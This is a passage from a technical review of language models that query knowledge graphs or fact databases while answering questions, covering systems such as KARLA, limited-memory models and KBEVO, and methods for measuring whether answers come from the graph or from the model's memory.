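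Think-on-Graph, Graph-constrained Reasoning and Plan-on-Graph each improved on GPT-4o by only 5 to 6 points, whereas putting the right triples in the prompt improved it by almost 31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the right facts is still the main obstacle. Their conclusion is convincing, although the result with the right triples, in the last column, is an upper limit, because selecting exactly the triples that support an answer is already most of the task. Even with those triples, GPT-4o got 15% of the questions wrong.

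Liu and colleagues found much larger gains in 2026. With GPT-4.1-mini, their system raised F1 from 47.7 to 78.0 on WebQuestionsSP and from 32.1 to 57.8 on Complex WebQuestions. Some of the improvement may come from a better method and some from benchmarks that reward agreement with Freebase. They didn't test the system on the new benchmark, so these two effects can't be separated. The newest model they used, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 70.2% on 500 constrained questions, but they gave no score for it without the graph.

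For well-known facts, a graph now adds little. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone answered 90.4% of FreebaseQA correctly, compared with 63.3% in 2020 for Facts as Experts with its fact memory. In the Graph-constrained Reasoning experiments, GPT-4o-mini alone got 91 of 100 CommonsenseQA questions right, and adding ConceptNet raised this to 94.

Wang, Hu and colleagues make a broader case for graphs in *Position*, a review article from May 2026. They argue that graphs can supply current facts without retraining, help organise a model's reasoning, and improve its handling of structured material such as code and databases. The first argument is the most relevant to answering questions, and it applies best to facts that are too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned.

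Reported figures show that keeping a graph current can be slow. One system that uses a language model to build the graph from documents took 281 minutes to process a million tokens with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues describe graphs as easy to update, but they also report that most systems of this kind have to rebuild the whole graph after a small change to the documents. One newer method cuts update time by 95%. An existing graph such as Wikidata doesn't have to be built, and correcting one of its triples takes a single edit.

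The two main benchmarks take their reference answers from Freebase, which is no longer updated, so they cannot measure how much current facts help a system. Using a graph with newer facts may even lower a system's score.

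## Models that look up facts while writing, 2025–2026

The Compositional Chain-of-Relations turns one question into a query and returns the result. Longer writing needs many facts, and nobody can list them all in advance. A biography, for example, may need a birth date in its first sentence and an employer in its third. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to pause mid-sentence, query a store of facts, and continue with the result.

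These models also address the problem that made many edits fail in Facts as Experts, where facts stored in the model's weights could override a corrected memory slot. One approach tries to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Another leaves the weights unchanged but inserts the stored value directly into the text, so the weights can't override it.

### Leaving the facts out of training

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, took the first approach. They trained small models from scratch on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, after a program had inserted a lookup before each fact that it could write as a triple. Their example is a sentence about Napoleon:

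Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages in this way. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned from the sample and annotated the rest. Together the lookups formed a database of 54.6 million triples.

In ordinary training, a model tries to predict every token and adjusts its weights to reduce its loss. Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out of the loss:

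loss = −Σ_t m_t log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here m_t is 0 for the tokens of a looked-up value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else.

In an invented example where each item is one token, the model gives "Napoleon" a probability of 0.9, "Birth Date" 0.8, the looked-up date 0.001, and the repeated date 0.95. The four losses are 0.11, 0.22, 6.91 and 0.05. In ordinary training, the looked-up date would account for 95% of the total, so the model would reduce its loss most by memorising Napoleon's birthday. Leaving the looked-up date out of the loss reduces the total to 0.38, most of which comes from writing the query. The repeated date adds only 0.05 because the model can copy it from the lookup.

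When the trained model writes an entity and a relation, a program uses sentence embeddings to compare them with the stored triples. It returns the value of the closest match, or "unknown" if nothing is similar enough.

### What the lookups added

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, the final version of this work, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) used three tests to compare the models with ordinary ones trained on the same text. FActScore splits a generated biography into single claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual statement. The PopQA questions they used are about little-known people and things.

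| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited-memory, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same, with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

On two of the tests, the limited-memory model comes close to Llama 2, which is about 18 times larger, and it is well ahead on PopQA. It performs about as well as the ordinary model on general language tasks.

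With the database switched off, the model's T-REx accuracy fell 8.5 to 13.5 points below that of the ordinary model at all four sizes tested, which suggests that fewer facts had entered the weights. Part of the drop could instead come from removing lookups that the model had learned to rely on. A score of 38.5% shows that the weights still held many facts. Any mention of a fact that the annotating program missed stayed in the loss as ordinary text, so the model could still memorise it.

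A sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura shows how lookups can fail. The model queried the year he joined his club, received the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and wrote "2013". The program had probably matched the query to a similar entry about the club. Readers can see from the lookup that it didn't supply the year, which supports the claim by Zhao and colleagues that errors are easy to trace. The model also wrote, without a lookup, that Itakura made his international debut against Chile. A smaller model looked up the opponent and wrote "Uruguay".

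Loose matching also makes edits harder. The database has 8.5 million relation names, averaging about six triples each. If it stores a birthday under both "Birth Date" and "Date of Birth", someone who corrects one entry may leave the other wrong. Zhao and colleagues tried allowing only queries that exist in the database, using a prefix tree like the one in Graph-constrained Reasoning. This lowered the FActScore of the 382-million-parameter model from 31.9 to 23.5.

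### Deleting an author

Verga and colleagues had left deletion to future work in 2020. Zhao and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. They removed the entries for 5% of the data and compared the resulting model with one never trained on those authors. The two did not differ significantly in a statistical test, and performance on other questions did not suffer. NPO, a leading method that removes facts by retraining the weights, made the model less useful.

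This is good evidence that deletion works when the weights never held the fact. It is weaker evidence about famous people, because the experiment used invented authors, whom the base model could not have read about beforehand. The team also used an existing Llama model adapted to make lookups, instead of one of the models they had trained from scratch.

The design also requires a large model to annotate the entire training corpus, and every lookup adds tokens to the text. The models are tiny, so each took at most eight days to train on one H100 graphics processor, but larger ones would need more compute. The method can't remove facts from an existing language model without retraining it from scratch.

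### Queries that nobody can read

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, changed the query from text to a vector. When the model reaches a fact, it writes one special token, and a program searches the database using the model's internal vector at that token. The program returns a short piece of readable text, which the database links to its source document.

With 360 million parameters, the new model scored 46.5% on PopQA, compared with 26.6% for a rebuilt version of the earlier design. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it scored 21.2% against 5.6%, and the two tied on T-REx. The earlier work reported 50.8% on PopQA, far above the rebuilt version's score, so the size of the advantage may depend on the setup. But the new model, which uses vector queries, also outperformed a version that Feldman and colleagues trained to write its queries as plain questions.

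The new model is more accurate, but its lookups are harder to understand. Most of its PopQA errors came from retrieving the wrong text, and a person can see that the text is wrong but not what the model was searching for. Editing is also more laborious, because the database has a separate entry for every place where the annotating program marked a fact. The Wikipedia version has about 240 million entries, and an editor correcting Napoleon's birthday would have to find every entry that contains it.

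### KARLA and the population of Paris

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query YAGO, an existing general knowledge graph with 49 million entities and 109 million facts. They also trained versions for PrimeKG, a biomedical graph.

KARLA gives each of the 99 YAGO relations it uses its own token, so the model can choose the wrong relation but can't invent one. When Crespin and colleagues let it write relation names as ordinary text instead, up to 11% of its queries on PopQA used relations that don't exist in the graph.

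One of their example triples is (Paris, populationTotal, 2,047,602). If a user asks how many people live in Paris, the answer takes shape as follows:

1. A program links "Paris" in the question to an entity in YAGO. It finds ten candidates by comparing embeddings, and a small language model uses the surrounding text to pick the French capital over, say, Paris in Texas. The program then adds a short description of the city to the prompt.
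2. The model begins, "Paris has a population of", and then writes the token for populationTotal.
3. It writes "Paris" between two markers that identify the subject. This completes the query, and the model pauses.
4. The program links this "Paris" to the graph as well and looks for a triple with that subject and relation.
5. It finds the triple and inserts "2,047,602" into the text between two more markers. If the object is an entity, a short description follows it.
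6. The model reads the inserted value and continues the sentence.

If the graph has no such triple, the program inserts a failure token at step 5, and the model completes the sentence from parametric memory.

If someone changes the stored population to 2,100,000, the same query inserts 2,100,000, even if the model has strongly memorized the old number. Facts as Experts would have blended the new value with its own prediction, and the limited-memory models have to copy a value after looking it up, which can introduce errors like "2013". KARLA inserts the stored value directly into the answer, so those few words come from a known triple and easily pass the cause test.

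### Teaching the model when to ask

The training text has to show the model when to query and which relation to choose. Ordinary text mentions some relations constantly and others hardly ever, so Crespin and colleagues generated their own. At each step, a program takes the relation with the fewest examples so far and picks a random entity that has it. It then adds up to six of the entity's other relations, skipping any that have reached an upper limit. With a target T of 1,000, the number of examples for every relation r satisfies

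T ≤ count(r) ≤ 2T.

GPT-5 mini turned each set of facts into a paragraph with the queries marked. A program checked that each paragraph used every fact and kept the objects' wording, and sent failures back for up to two more attempts. The YAGO corpus has 36,929 paragraphs. With 100 or fewer examples per relation, the models almost never wrote a correct query, but with 500 their accuracy rose sharply.

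As with the limited-memory models, inserted values don't count towards the loss. In 10% of training queries, the failure token replaces the value, so the model also learns to continue without one.

The 4-billion-parameter model matched the subject and relation of the reference query 91.0% of the time for YAGO and 97.0% for PrimeKG on new paragraphs about entities missing from the training text. Nearly all the YAGO errors involved the relation, and some of these may be harmless because more than one relation can suit the same sentence.

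### Accuracy with and without the graph

The main comparison uses 1,399 PopQA questions about entities with little traffic on Wikipedia, and 100 biographies scored with FActScore. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| System | PopQA | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 23.41 | 24.16 |
| KARLA, every query fails | 24.66 | 33.8 |
| List of relations in the prompt, no training | 41.74 | 30.0 |
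| The entity's neighbouring facts in the prompt | 56.17 | 56.8 |
| KARLA without the description in the prompt | 66.98 | 39.07 |
| KARLA | 80.91 | 58.9 |

The second row is a strong control because the model has the same weights and writes the same kind of query but gets nothing back. Its PopQA score falls by 56 points, to roughly that of the untrained model, so the gain on PopQA comes from the returned values rather than the extra training.

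Removing the description lowers the PopQA score by 14 points. The model probably uses the description to identify what kind of thing it is writing about, and hence which relation to query. A description such as "Italian film director" could sometimes give away an answer, but that probably isn't the main reason for the drop, because when every query failed, the description apparently stayed in the prompt and hardly helped.

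On PopQA, KARLA also scores nearly 25 points higher than Qwen3 with the entity's neighbouring facts in its prompt. This comparison favours KARLA somewhat, since Qwen3 was not trained to use those facts. Luo and colleagues had shown with their fine-tuned models how much such training can help.

KARLA has no clear lead on biographies. In Crespin and colleagues' FActScore results, putting the neighbouring facts in the prompt, which they call graph RAG, scores higher at three of the four model sizes, by 0.1, 1.8 and 0.9 points. KARLA scores higher only at 4 billion parameters, by 2.1 points. Yet they write that KARLA "outperforms graph RAG on both datasets". They also describe KARLA without descriptions as only slightly behind on this test, although the gap at 4 billion parameters is almost 18 points.

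At 4 billion parameters, KARLA writes biographies with an average of 41.2 claims, compared with 32.9 for the prompt version. Multiplying these averages by the scores gives about 24 supported and 17 unsupported claims for KARLA, compared with about 19 and 14 for the prompt version. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a reader minds the errors.

On passages without queries, KARLA's specialisation also makes it predict the text less well than a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the same paragraphs in plain form.

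### Giving Bulgaria the facts of Slovakia

Crespin and colleagues built a benchmark called Counterfactual YAGO to test edits. They took 400 entities, spread evenly from obscure to famous, and replaced all of each entity's facts with those of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's population, leader and founding date. Swapping whole sets keeps the facts consistent, so a country doesn't end up with one country's population and another's area.

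They then asked 1,072 questions covering 52 relations, without retraining KARLA. It gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for Qwen3 4B, which was given the altered facts in its prompt.

| Popularity on Wikipedia | KARLA | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3 | 89.1 |
| Second quarter | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Third quarter | 95.6 | 92.3 |
| Highest quarter | 95.6 | 77.8 |

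KARLA's accuracy barely depends on an entity's popularity, while the version that gets the facts in its prompt is least accurate on the most famous entities, presumably because the model remembers those best. In one case, the prompt gave Bulgaria's founding date as 1 January 1993, but the model answered 1 January 1946, which matches neither the altered graph nor the real world. In another, the prompt gave the name for Bulgaria's people as "Slūfākiyyūn", a transliterated Arabic word for Slovaks, and the model answered "Bulgarians". The second example is a little unfair, since a careful human reader might also suspect a mistake in the prompt.

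Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact gap depends on the prompt's wording, and again only KARLA had special training. The questions also suit KARLA. One asks for "the population number of Bulgaria", which almost repeats the relation name populationNumber. More natural wording could produce more wrong queries, and most of KARLA's remaining errors already come from wrong relations and wrongly linked entities.

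KARLA's 96.1% is far above the 30% that Facts as Experts scored when Verga and colleagues overwrote its facts, although the two tests used different questions. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on the altered facts took hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy, whereas KARLA needed only the new graph.

The test didn't measure side effects, because every question concerned an altered entity. KARLA's design suggests there would be few, since editing the triples about Bulgaria doesn't change those about France. But inserted values stay in the text and can influence what the model writes next.

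### Where KARLA's control ends

KARLA's weak point is deleting facts. If someone deletes the population of Paris, the query for it fails and the model completes the sentence from memory, as it was trained to do. Qwen3 has probably memorized roughly how many people live in Paris, so it may still state the deleted fact. The failure token shows where this happens, so a program could stop the model there or mark the sentence as unsupported.

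The graph also controls only the inserted words, which make up 22% of the tokens in the YAGO test paragraphs. The model writes the rest. Suppose it writes "The population of Paris has fallen to" and then queries the graph. The number will match the triple, but the model generated "has fallen to" before retrieving it. If an editor later raises the stored figure, the sentence could become false even though the edit worked. In the biographies, 41% of the claims by the 4-billion-parameter KARLA lacked support, which suggests that the surrounding text is a problem in practice.

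When a query has several answers, the program picks one at random. This works for Crespin and colleagues' example, a sentence that mentions one of Elvis Presley's awards, but not for a question about the award he won in a particular year. The answer can also change between runs without any edit.

Each query follows only one link, so finding the population of France's capital would take two queries, with the result of the first used as the subject of the second. Crespin and colleagues leave such questions to future work. Adding a new relation requires more training, because the model has to learn a new token. The PopQA results depend on unusually clear names, because the team replaced ambiguous ones with Wikipedia titles. Mistakes in entity linking would probably lower accuracy more in everyday use.

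### Is this still reading comprehension?

The tests of KARLA provide a question and a graph but no passage, so they measure something closer to answering from memory while looking up facts in the graph. This ability is useful, but it is different from comprehending a given text.

One could put a passage in KARLA's prompt. For the garment question, the model might query what type of place Brooklyn is and insert "borough", but the final answer would still have to come from the passage. The model would combine the passage and the inserted fact through its ordinary attention layers. KARLA is easy to check because its answers come directly from triples, which would no longer be the case.

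A passage can also conflict with the graph. If a history book gives the population of Paris in 1900, a reader should answer with that figure. KARLA queries the graph when it is about to state a fact, so it could insert the modern number instead. Crespin and colleagues did not report testing either situation.

### A model that writes its own triples

*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) returns to reading passages. Its system, KBEVO, writes down the facts in passages as triples, then queries those triples mid-sentence while answering questions. This is close to one of Chao Wang's related questions, whether a system could turn the text itself into a graph and get the answer from that.

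KBEVO trains Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, first to imitate examples from Gemini and then by reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes four sets of triples and answers the question eight times with each set. Each answer's reward is its F1 score, and each set's reward is the average over its eight answers. If the four sets average 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, training makes sets like the first more likely and sets like the last less likely.

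Noonan and colleagues retrained Search-R1, which learns to search the original text, on the same Qwen3 models and compared it with KBEVO. The figures are exact match scores for the 4-billion-parameter versions. The first three benchmarks contain questions that need several facts.

| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBEVO before reinforcement | 35.6 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 54.3 |
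| KBEVO | 46.1 | 26.4 | 51.4 | 62.5 |
| Search-R1 | 51.1 | 22.6 | 50.4 | 71.8 |

Reinforcement clearly helps, and the triples preserve enough of the text for KBEVO to compete with methods that search the text directly, though it still scores 2.4 points lower on average.

They also tested edits on 1,000 questions, replacing the facts behind 100 or 356 of them with false ones. KBEVO remained well ahead of Search-R1. But in this test KBEVO queried clean triples that came with the dataset, not triples it had written itself, while Search-R1 had to find the facts in longer passages. The score also mixes edited and unedited questions, so with 100 edits, a system that ignored all of them could still get up to 90% right.

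The bigger concern is whether the passages support the triples. The reward depends only on the answers, so it does not directly penalise invented facts. A language model checked triples from earlier versions of the models against the source text. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of unsupported triples rose from 1.5% before reinforcement learning to 6.2% after it. The model also wrote more triples, about 299 per example instead of 166, so the number of unsupported ones per example grew from roughly 2 or 3 to about 19.

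Before reinforcement, 9.3% of the model's chains of lookups retrieved at least one unsupported triple, and afterwards 42.0% did. Accuracy was then 30.5% for those chains and 48.8% for the others. When Noonan and colleagues removed the unsupported triples, overall accuracy rose from 41.2% to 43.6%. They conclude that the model isn't scoring well by inventing convenient facts and that the false triples mostly act as noise. The filtering result supports this, but a person checking an answer in the database may still find a triple that isn't in the passage.

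Even a perfectly faithful set of triples would lack any facts the passages leave out. For example, KBEVO could write from the sentence about the garment industry that the trade is recovering in Brooklyn, but it would need another source for the fact that Brooklyn is a borough.

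## Telling graph facts from the model's own memory, 2021–2026

KARLA inserts a graph value directly into its answer, so the source of those words is clear. Most other systems give the facts to a language model and let it write the answer, which makes the source harder to identify. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The graph links Paris to France and France to the euro, but a language model has almost certainly also learned this in training. If it answers "Euro", nobody can tell whether the two triples had any effect.

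Researchers have several ways to find out, and each leaves something open.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question without the graph | Whether the model can answer from memory | Which source it uses when it has both |
| Replace a fact with a false one | Whether the answer follows the supplied fact | Whether the model needed the true fact, which agreed with its memory |
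| Delete a fact | Whether the answer depends on that fact | Whether the fact mattered, if memory or another fact can replace it |
| Record the steps | Whether a query or the model produced the answer | What the model relied on when it wrote the answer |
| Inspect the network | Which parts push towards which answer | Whether those parts do the same for other questions |

### Swapped names in passages

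Early tests replaced facts in passages rather than in graphs. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answers are names, dates or numbers and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage, usually with another answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues call such a disagreement between a text and a model's memory a knowledge conflict.

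They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of altered questions on which it keeps the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

The ratio excludes answers that match neither the original answer nor the substitute, which were common. For example, after a swap in a passage about the name "El Pollo Loco", which means "The Crazy Chicken", a model answered "the oiled bird".

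The main model in these tests was T5. When trained on Natural Questions, a standard question set, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases. When trained on news questions, it kept the original in up to 75% of cases. Larger versions relied more on memory. As the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training.

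Training could also remove most of this tendency. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Exact match rose from 32.9 to 40.0 on questions with unfamiliar answers but fell from 70.9 to 64.9 on the training questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a reader trained with several passages per question. T5's tendency to repeat memorized answers therefore depended heavily on its training, and its figures are a poor guide to current models.

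### Current models under the same conflict

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, it first answered from memory, and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the false answer.

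| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | After answering, best-known third of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 53.8 |

Four of the five models almost always accept a single false sentence. They resist more once their own answer is in the conversation, especially when the subject is well known. Crespin and colleagues saw a similar effect of fame when they put altered graph facts in a prompt as a comparison with KARLA. Some resistance is reasonable, however. One false sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator, which a careful reader would reject too.

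DeepSeek's results show how to compute the share of answers that follow memory. After answering from memory, the model adopted the false answer in 53.4% of cases and gave neither answer in 25.5%. The remaining 21.1% kept the earlier answer, so

M = 21.1 / (21.1 + 53.4) = 0.28, or 28%.

The result depends heavily on how the "neither" cases are counted. If they count as resistance, 46.6% of answers failed to follow the document. The other four models gave neither answer in 0.7% to 5.9% of cases, which puts Claude's memorization ratio between about 10% and 14%.

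"Memory" here means the answer the model gave without a document, right or wrong. DeepSeek answered only 39.6% of the questions correctly that way, so when it kept its earlier answer, that answer was often wrong. A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may follow the text because it treats the text as reliable or because it never learned the original answer. The paper proposes a susceptibility score that gives more detail about such cases.

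Instructions had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata varied. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. A designer who puts graph facts in a prompt can therefore get most models to defer to those facts by clearly telling them to.

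A model's memory of facts that change over time may be harder to override with a text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact is changeable or disputed predicts a model's resistance to a text better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but most of those questions concerned stable facts about films and books. If the first result holds for graph facts, models most resist texts about the facts that editors most often need to update.

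Partial changes can also be harder to handle than complete ones. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar entities in a document with fictitious ones. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models fell as the share of replacements rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. An ordinary correction to a knowledge graph resembles a partly changed document, because it changes one fact and leaves the familiar ones around it. KARLA's edit test didn't cover such partial changes, because it replaced all of an entity's facts together.

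### Recording where the answer came from

For their chain-of-relations system, Liu and colleagues record how the system reached each answer instead of altering the facts. They sort answers into three states and give each state a weight w:

- Structured (w = 1): running a query on the graph produced the final answer.
- Synthesis (w = 0.5): the graph supplied candidates or other partial results, and the model used its own knowledge to settle the answer.
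- Parametric (w = 0): the model answered without graph evidence.

The Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over N questions, and its companion, Faithful-F1, multiplies that average by the ordinary F1 score:

KGR = (1/N) Σ_i w(a_i), and Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1,

where a_i is the state of answer i. Suppose a system answers ten questions, six by query, two by filtering candidates from memory and two from memory alone. Its KGR is (6 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 70%. If its F1 is 60, its Faithful-F1 is 42.

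These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini:

| System | WebQuestionsSP F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 | Complex WebQuestions F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no graph | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

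KGR is useful because F1 alone does not show whether a model's answers came from the graph. The model in the first row has no graph but still gets an F1 of 46.4 on WebQuestionsSP. KGR also reflects how much the second chain of relations contributes, falling from 69.1 to 49.8 on Complex WebQuestions when that chain is removed.

However, KGR classifies the procedure and does not by itself measure what caused the answer. Think-on-Graph scores 56.5, but its KGR could not exceed 50 if all its answers were in the synthesis state. At least 13% of its answers therefore count as structured, even though the language model writes every final answer. The model may have copied some answers from the paths it had just read and recalled others from training. The structured label is more convincing for the chain-of-relations system, where the query returns the answer directly.

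The 0.5 weight is a convention, and it makes the average hard to interpret. A KGR of 69.1 could mean that 69.1% of answers were structured and the rest parametric, or that 38.2% were structured and the rest synthesis. Faithful-F1 multiplies two averages, so it doesn't show whether the correct answers are the ones that came from the graph. Two systems that each answer half their questions correctly and take half their answers from the graph both get a Faithful-F1 of 25, even if one system's graph answers are all correct and the other's are all wrong, with every correct answer coming from the model's memory.

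### Taking the right triples away

One can find out what the facts contribute by removing them and asking the question again. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions, each with about 50 Wikidata triples. In some runs, Canedo replaced the triples with those from an unrelated question. One prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, and another let them add their own knowledge. The paper reports F1 scores.

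| Triples in the prompt | Only the supplied facts | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| For this question | 57.9 | 62.7 |
| For another question | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| None | 3.5 | 29.9 |

The 23.1 is an average over two very different groups of questions. F1 with the wrong triples was 55.1 on questions the models could answer without a graph and 0.6 on those they could not. This is good evidence that the correct answers given with the wrong triples came from memory. It also shows why a test on famous facts can make a system look more robust than it would be on a company's private graph, which the model has never seen.

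The same study shows that a comparison with models that have no graph can mislead if the two groups get different instructions. In Canedo's first version, only the models given triples had to stick to the supplied facts. The graph then appeared to lower F1 by 8.2 points on three-link questions and by 33.8 on four-link questions. Canedo withdrew this finding after giving both groups the same instruction. The graph then raised F1 by 26.8 and 14.7 points, respectively, although the four-link gain rests on only 12 questions and could be chance.

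The table's comparison of the two prompts with the right triples is unreliable because the result depends on how the scoring program parses free-form answers. The freer prompt scores 4.5 points higher under one method, and the strict prompt scores 3.9 points higher under another. The freer prompt also had slightly different wording when there were no triples, so the gap between 29.9 and 23.1 doesn't isolate how much wrong facts suppress the model's memory.

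Irrelevant triples did little harm as long as the ones leading to the answer stayed in the prompt. When Canedo replaced all the others, about half of the total, F1 changed by only 0.3 points. The share of cited triples that matched a triple in the supplied graph fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. Canedo takes this to mean that the models cited irrelevant triples more often, but an irrelevant triple from the prompt would still count as a match. Requiring models to list their evidence before answering improved citations by 2.8 points but lowered F1 by 2.1.

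### One question, five graphs

Pham and colleagues made narrower changes. For each of 4,028 questions with evidence from Wikidata, they built five versions of the graph, keeping the question and its four answer options the same. In the currency example, the options would include the euro, the French franc, and a statement that the information is insufficient. The table gives accuracy for a Qwen3.5 model that always received retrieved graph facts.

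| Version of the graph | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Euro | 60.9 |
| Similar entities added, such as a former currency | Euro | 59.3 |
| Entities with many links added | Euro | 59.9 |
| A necessary link removed | Insufficient information | 54.6 |
| Answer replaced | French franc | 42.4 |

Replacing the answer lowers accuracy by 18.5 points compared with the intact graph. Since the question and options stay the same, the drop must come from the changed evidence. Conflict with the model's memory is a likely reason, but accuracy alone doesn't show how often the model wrongly chose the answer it remembered. Raman and colleagues had altered every link in a graph at once, so they could not isolate the effect of replacing a single answer.

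The result for graphs with a removed link is harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that about 99% of these graphs contain a marker for an unknown entity, so a model could learn to look for the marker instead of checking whether the path is complete. A component they built to point the model to relevant facts raised accuracy on intact graphs from 62.8% to 69.0%, but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% when a link was missing. The remaining facts still looked relevant, and the model apparently answered when it should have declined.

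Some systems save time by consulting the graph only when the model seems not to know the answer. Pham and colleagues tested a program that made this decision from the question alone and used the graph for 31.6% of questions. When the answer in the graph had changed, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 32.7%. An edit to the graph can't affect the answer if the system doesn't consult the graph, and such a program is most likely to skip it for well-known facts.

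### Removing what the model cites

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested an agent that explores a graph and then cites the entities behind its answer. They dropped the five questions that the language model had answered correctly on its own, which left 25. The agent got 19 of these right. After they deleted the entities it had cited, it got 9 right. When they instead deleted the same number of uncited entities at random, it got 21 right.

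The agent changed its answer on 76% of questions after the cited entities were deleted, compared with 31% after random deletions, which control for the agent's variation between runs. The citations clearly pointed to evidence that mattered, but they were incomplete. With only the cited entities left in the graph, the standard agent got 17 questions right, but a version that had to submit its evidence before answering fell from 20 to 7. The agents visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two, and some of the uncited ones evidently helped them find their way through the graph. With 25 questions, small differences such as 19 against 17 mean little.

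Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, use deletions to produce the explanation itself. Their system finds a path in a medical graph, removes its nodes, links and longer pieces in turn, and shows the user the item whose removal changed the answer most often as the most important. This comes closer to testing what caused the answer than displaying the path does, but their own example shows how the method can fail.

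The question asks how to classify a baby's condition when absent kidneys lead to too little amniotic fluid and underdeveloped lungs. The system chose "an association". Removing the middle node of the path, a form of high blood pressure in the lungs, changed the answer to "a sequence", the correct term. Removing a larger piece that included the same node left the answer at "an association". If the missing fact had caused the change, the larger deletion should have caused it too. The smaller deletion left a relation with nothing at one end, and the model may have reacted to the broken text. The user nevertheless reads that this node was the most important condition for answering, even though removing it corrected a mistake.

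The position of a deleted fact also matters. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of the links from each question's graph, choosing them in four ways, and compared each system's scores before and after. Removing links near the answer lowered scores most. Removing links that were near the entity in the question but didn't touch the answer often made no difference and sometimes raised scores. Wang and colleagues warn that a lower score alone doesn't show whether the needed fact is gone or the system is using the remaining facts badly. Deleting the links around an answer can also remove its name from the prompt, which may account for part of the drop.

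Random deletion gives a rougher measure of how much a system depends on its graph. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) reports that, with 5% to 25% of the links missing, methods that follow the graph link by link lose much more accuracy than methods that use it more loosely. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that its system stays well ahead of the same language model working without a graph, even with 40% of the graph missing. Memory therefore can't account for the system's overall score, although any particular correct answer could still have come from memory.

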